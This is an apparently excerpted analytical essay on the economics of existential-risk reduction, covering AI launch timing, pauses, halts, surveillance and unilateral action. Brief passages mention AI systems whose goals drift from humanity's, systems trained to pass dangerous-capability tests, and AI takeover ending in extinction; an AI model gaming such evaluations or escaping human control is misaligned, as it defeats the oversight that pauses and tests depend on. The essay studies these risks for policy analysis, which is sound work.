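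Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists 18 claims that might all be needed for the view that AI will end the time of perils and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. For example, AI must be able to deal with the other risks, it must stay aligned with humanity indefinitely, and there must be no unknown dangers ahead. If each claim independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be 0.56%. *Charting the precipice* warns against taking this number seriously, because the claims are related and some may be unnecessary. Several also concern moral questions or the quality of future lives rather than whether the risk will fall. Overall, though, it gives this version of the time of perils hypothesis a low probability.

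Even a low probability of a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but falls later, can remove most of the extra value of a lasting reduction. Consider a funder who gives a 10% chance to one century at 20% risk followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. Cutting the risk by a tenth for this century only is then worth about 2.1 centuries in expectation. A lasting cut that doesn't affect the 0.1% risk is worth about 2.5 centuries, only 1.2 times as much, compared with 5.6 times as much if the risk is certain to be constant. The ratio is smaller because the future after a time of perils is so valuable that getting through this century accounts for most of the benefit of either cut. If the funder gives the time of perils only a 1% chance, the lasting cut is worth 2.5 times as much as the temporary one.

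### What would keep the protection in place

Nobody has shown that any proposed measure would last for ever, or even for a few centuries. *High risk, low reward* questions whether institutions founded today will still exist, or have descendants, millions of years from now. Human civilisation is only about 60 centuries old, so we have no good reason from history to believe that any institution has much less than a 1% chance of failing per century.

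The model can include this possibility. Suppose that at the end of each century a measure has a probability *d* of lapsing, and that nobody ever restores it. The cut is then worth *fv*/(1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)). For a cut of 10%, this is the following multiple of the temporary cut:

| Chance of lapsing per century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
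| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 53 |
| 0% | 5.6 | 111 |

A small chance that the measure will lapse hardly matters when the background risk is high, because humanity probably won't survive long enough to lose the protection. When the background risk is low, a 10% chance of lapsing reduces the multiple from 111 to about 9, so anyone who relies on the larger figure needs strong evidence that the measure would last for many centuries.

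Thorstad describes the difficulty as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation makes sacrifices to keep risk low but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and it can't punish its descendants for being careless. A few careless generations can greatly raise the average risk. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. A world authority might be able to force later generations to comply, but its own leaders would also have to stay careful, and people who had no say in creating it might reasonably want to abolish it.

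Advocates of drastic measures often don't claim that the measures would be permanent. The refuges described earlier would operate for about 20 to 30 years, and a worldwide halt to a technology would last only as long as governments enforced it. Some conventional work might have lasting benefits. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI safe, later developers could keep using it without anyone having to fund the discovery again. Jeremy Gillen, another commenter on Harris, thought that safe and capable AI should also permanently reduce other existential risks.

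A technical solution could be temporary too. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer, replied that making AI safe might be impossible, and that people would then have to rely on layers of safeguards that could fail in any century. Rethink Priorities adds that an AI's goals might drift away from humanity's, or that someone malicious might gain control of it. Knowing how to build safe AI also doesn't prevent anyone from building unsafe AI. But knowledge is easy to copy and doesn't depend on a single institution, which gives it some advantage over a world authority.

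A funder can allow for this without knowing whether the research will succeed. Suppose that research and a world authority would both cut this century's risk by 10%, and that the authority has a 10% chance of lapsing each century. The research protects only this century unless it produces a permanent solution. To be worth as much as the authority, the research needs about a 7.5% chance of producing a permanent solution if the background risk is 1%, and about a 62% chance if the background risk is 20%.

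## What a halt to a technology costs

A worldwide halt to a dangerous technology would give researchers time to make it safe. Suppose the $1 trillion halt in the earlier example would cut existential risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points. The foundation's campaign, which costs $5 million and has a 1% chance of success, would then remove one basis point in expectation. A price of $5 million per basis point meets even NunoSempere's strictest threshold. Adding the halt's expected cost to the world raises the price to about $10 billion per basis point, more than three times his upper limit.

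The campaign's chance of success hardly affects the price society pays per basis point, because it changes the halt's expected cost and expected benefit in the same proportion. If the chance were 0.1%, the foundation would pay $50 million per basis point and society would still pay about $10 billion. Society might be right to pay that, since the newsletter calculation described earlier put the limit for governments at $165 billion.

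The lives lost to a halt may also matter more than the money. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, people would die because it was delayed.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, then every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

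Bostrom argued against hurrying, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming reason to do so. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the possible lives, while extinction loses them all. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A delay of one year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

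At $100 million per basis point of existential risk, conventional work could cut the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a basis point for about $1,000. Anyone who accepts the argument should give the lost time almost no weight, and ask whether the halt would lower the risk and what else its campaigners could have done.

However, the argument depends on the future being very long. In Thorstad's model, a constant risk of 20% per century makes the whole future worth only about four centuries, so one year is 0.25% of its value. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by roughly 0.25 percentage points, more than two million times the reduction needed if the future is very long.

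The argument also relies on an impersonal view, which counts the possible people whom a choice would bring into existence. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. Bostrom thought in 2003 that this would make existential risk very important, but not more important than everything else. If new technology might greatly extend people's lives, someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrived.

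### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the cost of halting superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, against the risk of building it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

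His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any year is about 0.07%. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

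(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is so high because people are assumed to live 35 times as long with superintelligence as the 40 years they would have without it. If they lived only 60 years with it, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those years were also twice as good as life today.

### How long to wait

Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, because researchers may be able to make the launch safer by taking more time. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best date. People die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch, which he sets at one in 40 per year, and at a rate *m*₁ of one in 1,400 per year after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and research reduces it at a steady rate *c*. Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is:

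(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p* exp(−*ct*))/*m*₁

The first term is the years that people can expect to live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest at:

*t* = (1/*c*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *c*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, the best time is now. The formula gives the following delays, in years:

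| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

There is a stronger case for launching a technology early when safety research is slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is also shorter when research is fast, because the launch soon becomes safe enough that further improvement is hardly worth the delay.

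When waiting is worthwhile at all, the risk remaining at the best time to launch is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *c*), regardless of the initial risk. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 32%. Launching then would have about a one in three chance of killing everyone, but another year of research would lower that chance by only about 1.6 percentage points, and about 1.6% of people would miss out on a long life by dying that year.

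The model probably underestimates how long people should wait, though, because it assumes they die at a steady rate of one in 40 a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million, because most people die late in life. With the real rate and research that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people facing a 50% risk should wait about 28 years instead of 9, until the risk is 12%. The best wait is somewhere between the two, since the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

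Bostrom tried several refinements to his model, and none radically changed his results. Giving less weight to distant years generally lengthens the optimal wait before launch, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Expecting life after launch to be much better shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because eventually all that matters is whether people reach that life.

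The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor a shorter delay.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress steadily, however. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has built artificial general intelligence, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems that may differ considerably from it. In the second, they have the real system and can study it under controlled conditions, perhaps with its help.

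He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months of the second phase, then fast progress for about a year. After that, the easier problems would run out, and progress would slow for several years before almost stopping. A pause at the start of the second phase would therefore improve safety far more than an equally long pause earlier. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, people should speed up the first phase to reach the productive part of the second sooner.

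He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then deploy it carefully. Tests could help them decide how much care to take. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, because developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

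The advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has seen yet. It also assumes that someone can stop at the right moment. If competition makes a late pause impossible, hurrying through the first phase only makes the danger arrive sooner.

### What a year's delay must achieve

The loss from a year's delay is easier to work out than the best launch date. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.76% of humanity. If AI would have saved all of them, on a person-affecting view the delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. If AI would have saved only half, the delay must cut the risk by 0.38 points. A slow rollout of the new medicines would not change these figures much, because the delay would postpone the whole rollout by a year.

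Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how high the risk is and how fast research reduces it. If a year's research removes 10% of the remaining risk, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 7%. The threshold is 13% if research removes 5%, and 43% if it removes 1%. These figures allow for the chance that the launch would have failed, in which case the people who died waiting would not have gained longer lives.

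At $100 million per basis point, a cut of 0.76 percentage points (76 basis points) would cost $7.6 billion. That is about four times the AI safety grants expected in 2026, but it is a small price for avoiding the deaths of 62 million people. Anyone who thinks research could still achieve that cut at that price should fund the research before asking for the delay.

### Whose lives count, and who agreed?

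In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom fears that politicians will take Bostrom's 2026 paper as a guide to policy. He first objects that it counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's reputation rests on his concern for people who might live in the distant future. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Haggstrom thinks a researcher is still responsible for which question he answers first, because there may be no time to answer the second.

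He also objects that the model ignores what people want. Most people care about what happens after their death, and he doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of dying in a catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since old and young people care about each other. That argument leaves out concern for people who are not yet born.

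Haggstrom's last objection is that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. This is a strong objection to a few companies deciding for everyone, but it doesn't show that waiting is neutral, because people who are dying now haven't consented to a delay either.

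Another objection compares two bargains. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies at once and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% get the long lives. Average life expectancy is the same in both, and Bostrom notes that his *x* could stand for the share of people expected to die. Yet the second bargain is monstrous, and the first seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3% who survive the second could have children.

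A defender can reply that deliberately killing people to benefit others is wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, and that the second bargain leaves people far more unequal. Bostrom also denies that his analysis implies any particular policy. These replies help, but the comparison shows that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to make a gamble acceptable.

### Risk in exchange for growth

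In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, people keep control of the economy and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the main decisions. If its goals match human welfare, consumption grows by as much as 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, they should choose AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

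That limit on acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. The 0.28% figure assumes a coefficient of 1.5, which puts a ceiling on how well off people can be, however much they consume. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, with no ceiling, and the planner would accept a risk of about 45%. Growiec and Prettner think that most studies of individuals support a coefficient above 1, but warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to extinction.

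The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich people already are. The model's published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. At that level they already have more than 99% of the maximum possible welfare, so growth can add little. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would allow a risk of about 6%.

Longer lives would raise the limit on acceptable risk further. Bostrom's calculations depend on longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner's main calculations leave out. This explains much of the gap between the limits of 0.28% and 97%. Growiec and Prettner report that superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%. A planner who cared only about growth would refuse to build AI at that risk. For someone who expected AI to end ageing, eliminating that risk entirely would not justify even a one-year delay.

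They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. Even with the lower risk aversion, the planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. The planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

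Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They are probably right, but they estimate the value of removing the entire risk, so a funder can't use their figures to decide whether the next dollar is better spent on research or on a halt.

### Why governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis

If cutting the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point justified a year's delay, a government would have to delay almost every technology that might be slightly dangerous. Shulman and Thornley think this is why governments can't base their policy on the value of the distant future. They imagine a government that pays researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies with only very small risks, and that raises taxes and cuts pensions and medical care to pay for its other precautions. People would also miss out on cures for diseases. Voters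 would soon remove this government, and Shulman and Thornley think imposing its policy on them would be wrong anyway.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should apply the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution. For the United States, they describe a ten-year programme of biosecurity, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume the programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with heavy discounting, the benefit is at least $646 billion. The 0.1-point reduction is their own judgment, and they consider 0.5 points more likely.

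In their view, going beyond this test would achieve little more. Most of the best projects already pass it, and projects that protect against the same danger make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous outbreak and a 10% chance that such an outbreak would destroy civilisation, which makes the overall risk 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but once a government has halved one, halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

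The same test can justify a halt. Cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 33,000 Americans in expectation, worth $231 billion at $7 million per life. A halt that cost Americans $1 trillion in lost products and income would pass if it cut the risk by a little over four basis points. But if AI would also have saved the lives of 0.76% of Americans, the halt would need to cut the risk by at least another 76 basis points. Whether a halt passes depends mostly on whether people expect AI to bring better products or an end to ageing, and officials have no agreed way to estimate the chance that it will end ageing.

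Shulman and Thornley would still let people pay to protect the distant future, and they think an average of $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion in total, would be enough to build extensive refuges. Supporters of a halt could also try to persuade voters to accept slower progress for the sake of their descendants. Shulman and Thornley want those who care most about the distant future to respect what voters decide, and not to lobby in private for more than the public would accept.

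### Short, conditional and indefinite pauses

On a person-affecting view, the loss from a pause grows with its length. The table assumes that AI would have prevented every death during the pause and that people keep dying at today's rate.

| Length of pause | Deaths | Cut in risk needed, person-affecting view | Cut in risk needed, on Bostrom's 2003 argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 million | 0.06 points | 0.00000001 points |
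| 6 months | 31 million | 0.38 points | 0.00000005 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.0000001 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points | 0.000001 points |

A permanent halt gives up the benefits altogether. In Bostrom's simplest model, such a halt is better for people alive today only if the risk is above 97%. On an impersonal view, it could itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity had no other way to reach its potential. Enhancing human intelligence might be another way, so a lasting ban on AI gives up less than a ban on all advanced technology.

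Supporters of an indefinite halt usually don't want it to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing centres it depends on and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. But such a treaty might be hard to end. Each generation of leaders could postpone the launch again if they were healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades.

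A conditional pause would begin only when tests showed that an AI system had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself and operating without human help. Development could resume once the developer had shown the system was safe. Little would be lost before the pause began, and if it did begin, researchers would have a more advanced system to study, as Bostrom recommends. Companies and governments might also accept a conditional pause more readily than an immediate one, since it doesn't require them to give up anything they are already doing.

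The drawback is that the tests have to work. A developer might train a system to pass them, or a dangerous ability might appear before anyone tests for it. An outright ban is also easier to explain to the public. Treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the warning before starting talks may be too late. They could instead negotiate now over a pause that begins later.

It also matters who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when someone catches up. However, when he was writing, the leading companies were only a few months apart. A national moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the armed forces and so move the work into secret military programmes. A verified international ban could cover military work too, but it might be harder to lift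 and could leave behind a powerful system of enforcement. He sees some promise in a limited agreement for the United States and China to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

Any pause in AI development could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and reject a later one that they needed. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively afterwards and left society no time to adapt. Less careful countries might carry on and take the lead. Bostrom considers many of these failures quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so his list supports designing a pause carefully but doesn't show that every pause would be a mistake.

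### Campaigning or research

Suppose AI would pose a 20% risk of extinction if launched today, research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and companies will launch in five years. The risk at launch would then be about 15.5%. A one-year halt just before the launch would lower it by 0.77 percentage points. Speeding up research so that it removed 6% of the remaining risk each year over the five years would lower it by 0.80 points, with no delay and no extra deaths.

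The extra research would cost about $8 billion, at $100 million per basis point of risk removed. A $5 million campaign with a 1% chance of securing the halt would remove 0.77 basis points in expectation, or one per $6.5 million. A donor who counted only the foundation's spending would think the campaign was about 15 times as cost-effective as research.

About 0.76% of people would die during the halt, and roughly 85% of them would have benefited from a successful launch, so this loss is equivalent to about 0.65 percentage points of extinction risk. Subtracting it leaves a net gain from the halt of only about 0.13 points, which raises the campaign's cost to about $39 million per basis point. Research still costs more, but less than three times as much. On this view, the halt would do more harm than good if the risk at launch were 12%, and the campaign would be a bad use of money however little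 it cost.

If we take an impersonal view and expect a long future, the deaths barely change the total, and the campaign keeps its fifteenfold advantage provided the 1% chance of success is right. That chance is a guess, and the example ignores the possibility that campaigning makes things worse. Bostrom warns that companies might respond by playing down the danger and pushing safety researchers aside, or that campaigners might lose credibility if nobody heeded them and no disaster followed. The whole benefit would disappear if campaigning also had a 1% chance of raising the risk by as much as the halt would lower it.

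Public pressure could also lead companies to do safety work that looks impressive instead of work that helps. But Bostrom notes that a campaign that fails to win a halt might still persuade governments to spend more on safety research, as a more acceptable alternative. A donor could fund both the campaign and the research, because a halt is worth much less if nobody funds research while it lasts.

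## Measures that could make things worse

Backfire means that a measure raises existential risk instead of lowering it. Suppose that a measure has a probability *p* of working, in which case it lowers the risk by *b*, and a probability *q* of backfiring, in which case it raises the risk by *h*. The expected net reduction is:

*pb* − *qh*

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of cutting existential risk by two percentage points. It removes an expected 20 basis points of risk at $50 million each, half the cost of research that removes risk at $100 million per basis point. But if the measure also has a 3% chance of raising the risk by five percentage points, the expected harm is 15 basis points. The net reduction is then five basis points at $200 million each, so the research is the better use of money.

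The result is very sensitive to the chance that the measure backfires. At 2%, the measure costs the same per basis point as the research. At 4% it achieves nothing, and at 5% it does more harm than good. Hardly anyone could tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance for a measure nobody has tried.

Conventional work can backfire too. NunoSempere, for example, thinks AI safety research may have done some harm, so a funder should subtract expected harm from both options. The amount subtracted will usually be larger for drastic measures, because many of them are hard to stop and anything powerful enough to cut the risk by several points can probably raise it by several points. If the funder could catch half of the backfires before they did any damage, the $1 billion measure would remove 12.5 basis points at $80 million each. With research at $100 million per basis point, the funder could pay up to $250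 million more for that ability and still do at least as well as by funding research.

### Black balls

Universal surveillance and world government are the clearest examples of measures that might either prevent an existential catastrophe or cause one. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for them in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

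Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists didn't know that before they investigated. If bombs had been easy to make, a few people would have used them, and governments could not have removed all glass and metal.

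The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

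Surveillance is meant to deal with those few people, and world government with states, which might also face strong incentives to do something disastrous. For example, a new weapon might give a great advantage to whichever country struck first. Some dangers would require both measures, because if even one country refused to monitor its citizens, someone there could release a pathogen that killed billions.

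Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that it gives us a reason, roughly proportional to its probability, to want more surveillance and global governance, and he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the objections. He also counts as devastation any event that kills 15% of the world's people or more than halves the world's economic output for over a decade, a threshold well below existential catastrophe. Someone comparing surveillance with other ways of reducing existential risk should therefore count only the risk of devastation from which humanity would never recover.

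### The price of watching everyone

In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year, or about $34 trillion over 30 years.

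To compare this with other measures, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will invent a black ball of the relevant kind in those 30 years, a 30% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe, and an 80% chance that surveillance would prevent that catastrophe. These numbers are invented. Surveillance would then remove 240 basis points of risk at about $140 billion per basis point. This is far above every funding bar, but just below the $165 billion that a government could pay under the newsletter calculation described earlier.

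The calculation so far leaves out the risk of tyranny. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a stable global regime that blocks further progress as an existential catastrophe. If a permanent tyranny would destroy all of humanity's potential, each additional 1% chance of one adds 100 basis points of existential risk. An additional 1% chance would reduce the benefit of surveillance to 140 basis points and raise the price to $240 billion per basis point, which fails the government's test. An additional 2.4% chance would cancel the benefit.

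Surveillance also creates a risk of tyranny even if no one ever invents a black ball. If the chance of one being invented were 2% instead of 10%, surveillance would prevent only 48 basis points of risk, while a 1% chance of tyranny would still add 100.

Tyranny is a bigger concern than the cost of the surveillance system, which Bostrom thinks might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But his cost estimate leaves out the harm to people who are wrongly suspected. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. He expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, more than 800,000 innocent people would go to prison.

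Narrower safeguards could make surveillance less useful. Bostrom suggests tracking dangerous materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. If such measures halved the danger, universal surveillance would remove only 120 basis points of risk, and a 1% chance of tyranny would reduce the net gain to 20 basis points. Each basis point of net gain would then cost about $1.7 trillion, roughly ten times what the government could justify. Bostrom warns that narrow safeguards protect against only some of the possible black balls and may work only for a while.

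### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait until a black ball appeared before they started watching everyone. The surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could turn it on.

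He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, but it could slow the response when hours matter, because any one of the bodies could block it.

Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny by making a rushed and less well-meaning project unnecessary. This depends on how likely the rushed project is. Suppose a surveillance system built in a crisis would have a 10% chance of leading to tyranny, and one built carefully would have a 1% chance. If there is a 20% chance that governments will build a system in a crisis unless they already have a careful one, the danger without the careful system is 2%, and building it halves that danger. If the chance of a crisis project is only 5%, the danger without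 the careful system is 0.5%, and building it doubles that danger.

World government would be hard to set up quickly. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and scrapping most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom concludes that we can't count on countries to cooperate in time once a new danger becomes obvious. The same history suggests that a campaign for world government has a low chance of success, which lowers its expected benefit.

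A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, there might be no other country left to show that people could live better under different rules. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. But its rivals might go to war to prevent that dominance, which could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to avert.

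### Do we live in a vulnerable world?

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers, but he had seen no data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also worried that extreme examples are a bad guide to policy. The lack of data is a good reason not to assume that the probability of a black ball is high, but it is weaker evidence that the probability is low, because a technology that suddenly made destruction easy would not show up in past trends.

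The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Growing surveillance could lead to creeping totalitarianism. That would radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance.

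This could happen, but a character in a novel is poor evidence of how often it would. It also might not matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from them by only 5 or 10%, because destroying it with a given technology might take anywhere from one such person to a great many. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk by a similar percentage. If surveillance prevented 80% of the catastrophes, the additional radicals would reduce that to about 78%. Repression that created radicals without catching many of them would be much worse.

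Ćirković recommends working against totalitarianism and deradicalising people. This would be of limited use for the same reason, although he thinks it would buy time. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares universal surveillance to buying a new car because you don't know which part of the old one is broken, when a good mechanic could tell you. Such a map would cost far less than monitoring everyone, and it might show which narrow safeguards to fund. It could also make things worse by helping malicious people find dangerous technologies.

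### Who speaks for humanity?

Other critics object more to the politics of such measures than to the estimates. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed treating human survival as a security matter but warned that national security thinking could make existential threats worse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, doubt that the idea of security can be separated so easily from states and their emergency powers. Unlike threats, which are usually direct and close, risks can be distant and uncertain, so measures against them have no obvious stopping point. Hobson and Corry fear that governments might pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

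In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accuse the field of existential risk studies of advocating dangerous ways to reduce risk. They argue that the field's dominant approach doesn't represent most people's values and suits the interests of elites who contribute to the danger, and they want its policy recommendations to be more democratic.

Hobson and Corry call the vulnerable world hypothesis the most dramatic example of where uncritical enthusiasm for security can lead. Ćirković thinks this misreads Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only as the threat does. He is right about the paper, since Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and explicitly leaves the overall judgment open. But Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications on the first page, and a government that wanted the powers he describes could exaggerate the threat. Outsiders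 might be unable to check its claims, because the evidence for a black ball could be too dangerous to publish.

### Acting alone

A government or company that doubted the world would ever agree might try to remove the danger by itself through a pivotal act, a single large action that changes the world enough to put humanity on a safer course. The researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, prefers to change course through many actions by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking. In an earlier post, he argued that even intending to carry out a pivotal act has harmful consequences. Rivals who learned of the plan would probably hurry to act first or try to stop it by force.

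A defender of pivotal acts can reply that agreement might come too late. Bostrom's account of the Cold War supports this, since everybody recognised the danger and that wasn't enough to produce a solution. If catastrophe is nearly certain without a pivotal act, and the group attempting one has a real chance of preventing it, even a large chance of backfire might be acceptable.

The defence depends on the group being right about how hopeless the alternatives are and how well its own plan would work. The same people would usually make both judgments, and nobody else could correct them before they acted. Critch's preferred process would also lead to mistakes, but more people could notice them.

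### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning people who can act alone will do so too often. Suppose that each of *N* people can take some action, that it would in fact do harm, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

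1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten people each have a 5% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 people it is 92%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because whether someone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, however sensible the average estimate is.

In 1859, for example, a wealthy farmer named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

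The formula exaggerates the danger if people tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a harmful action would be only 5%. People who study existential risk read many of the same arguments, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, but they disagree enough for the danger to be real.

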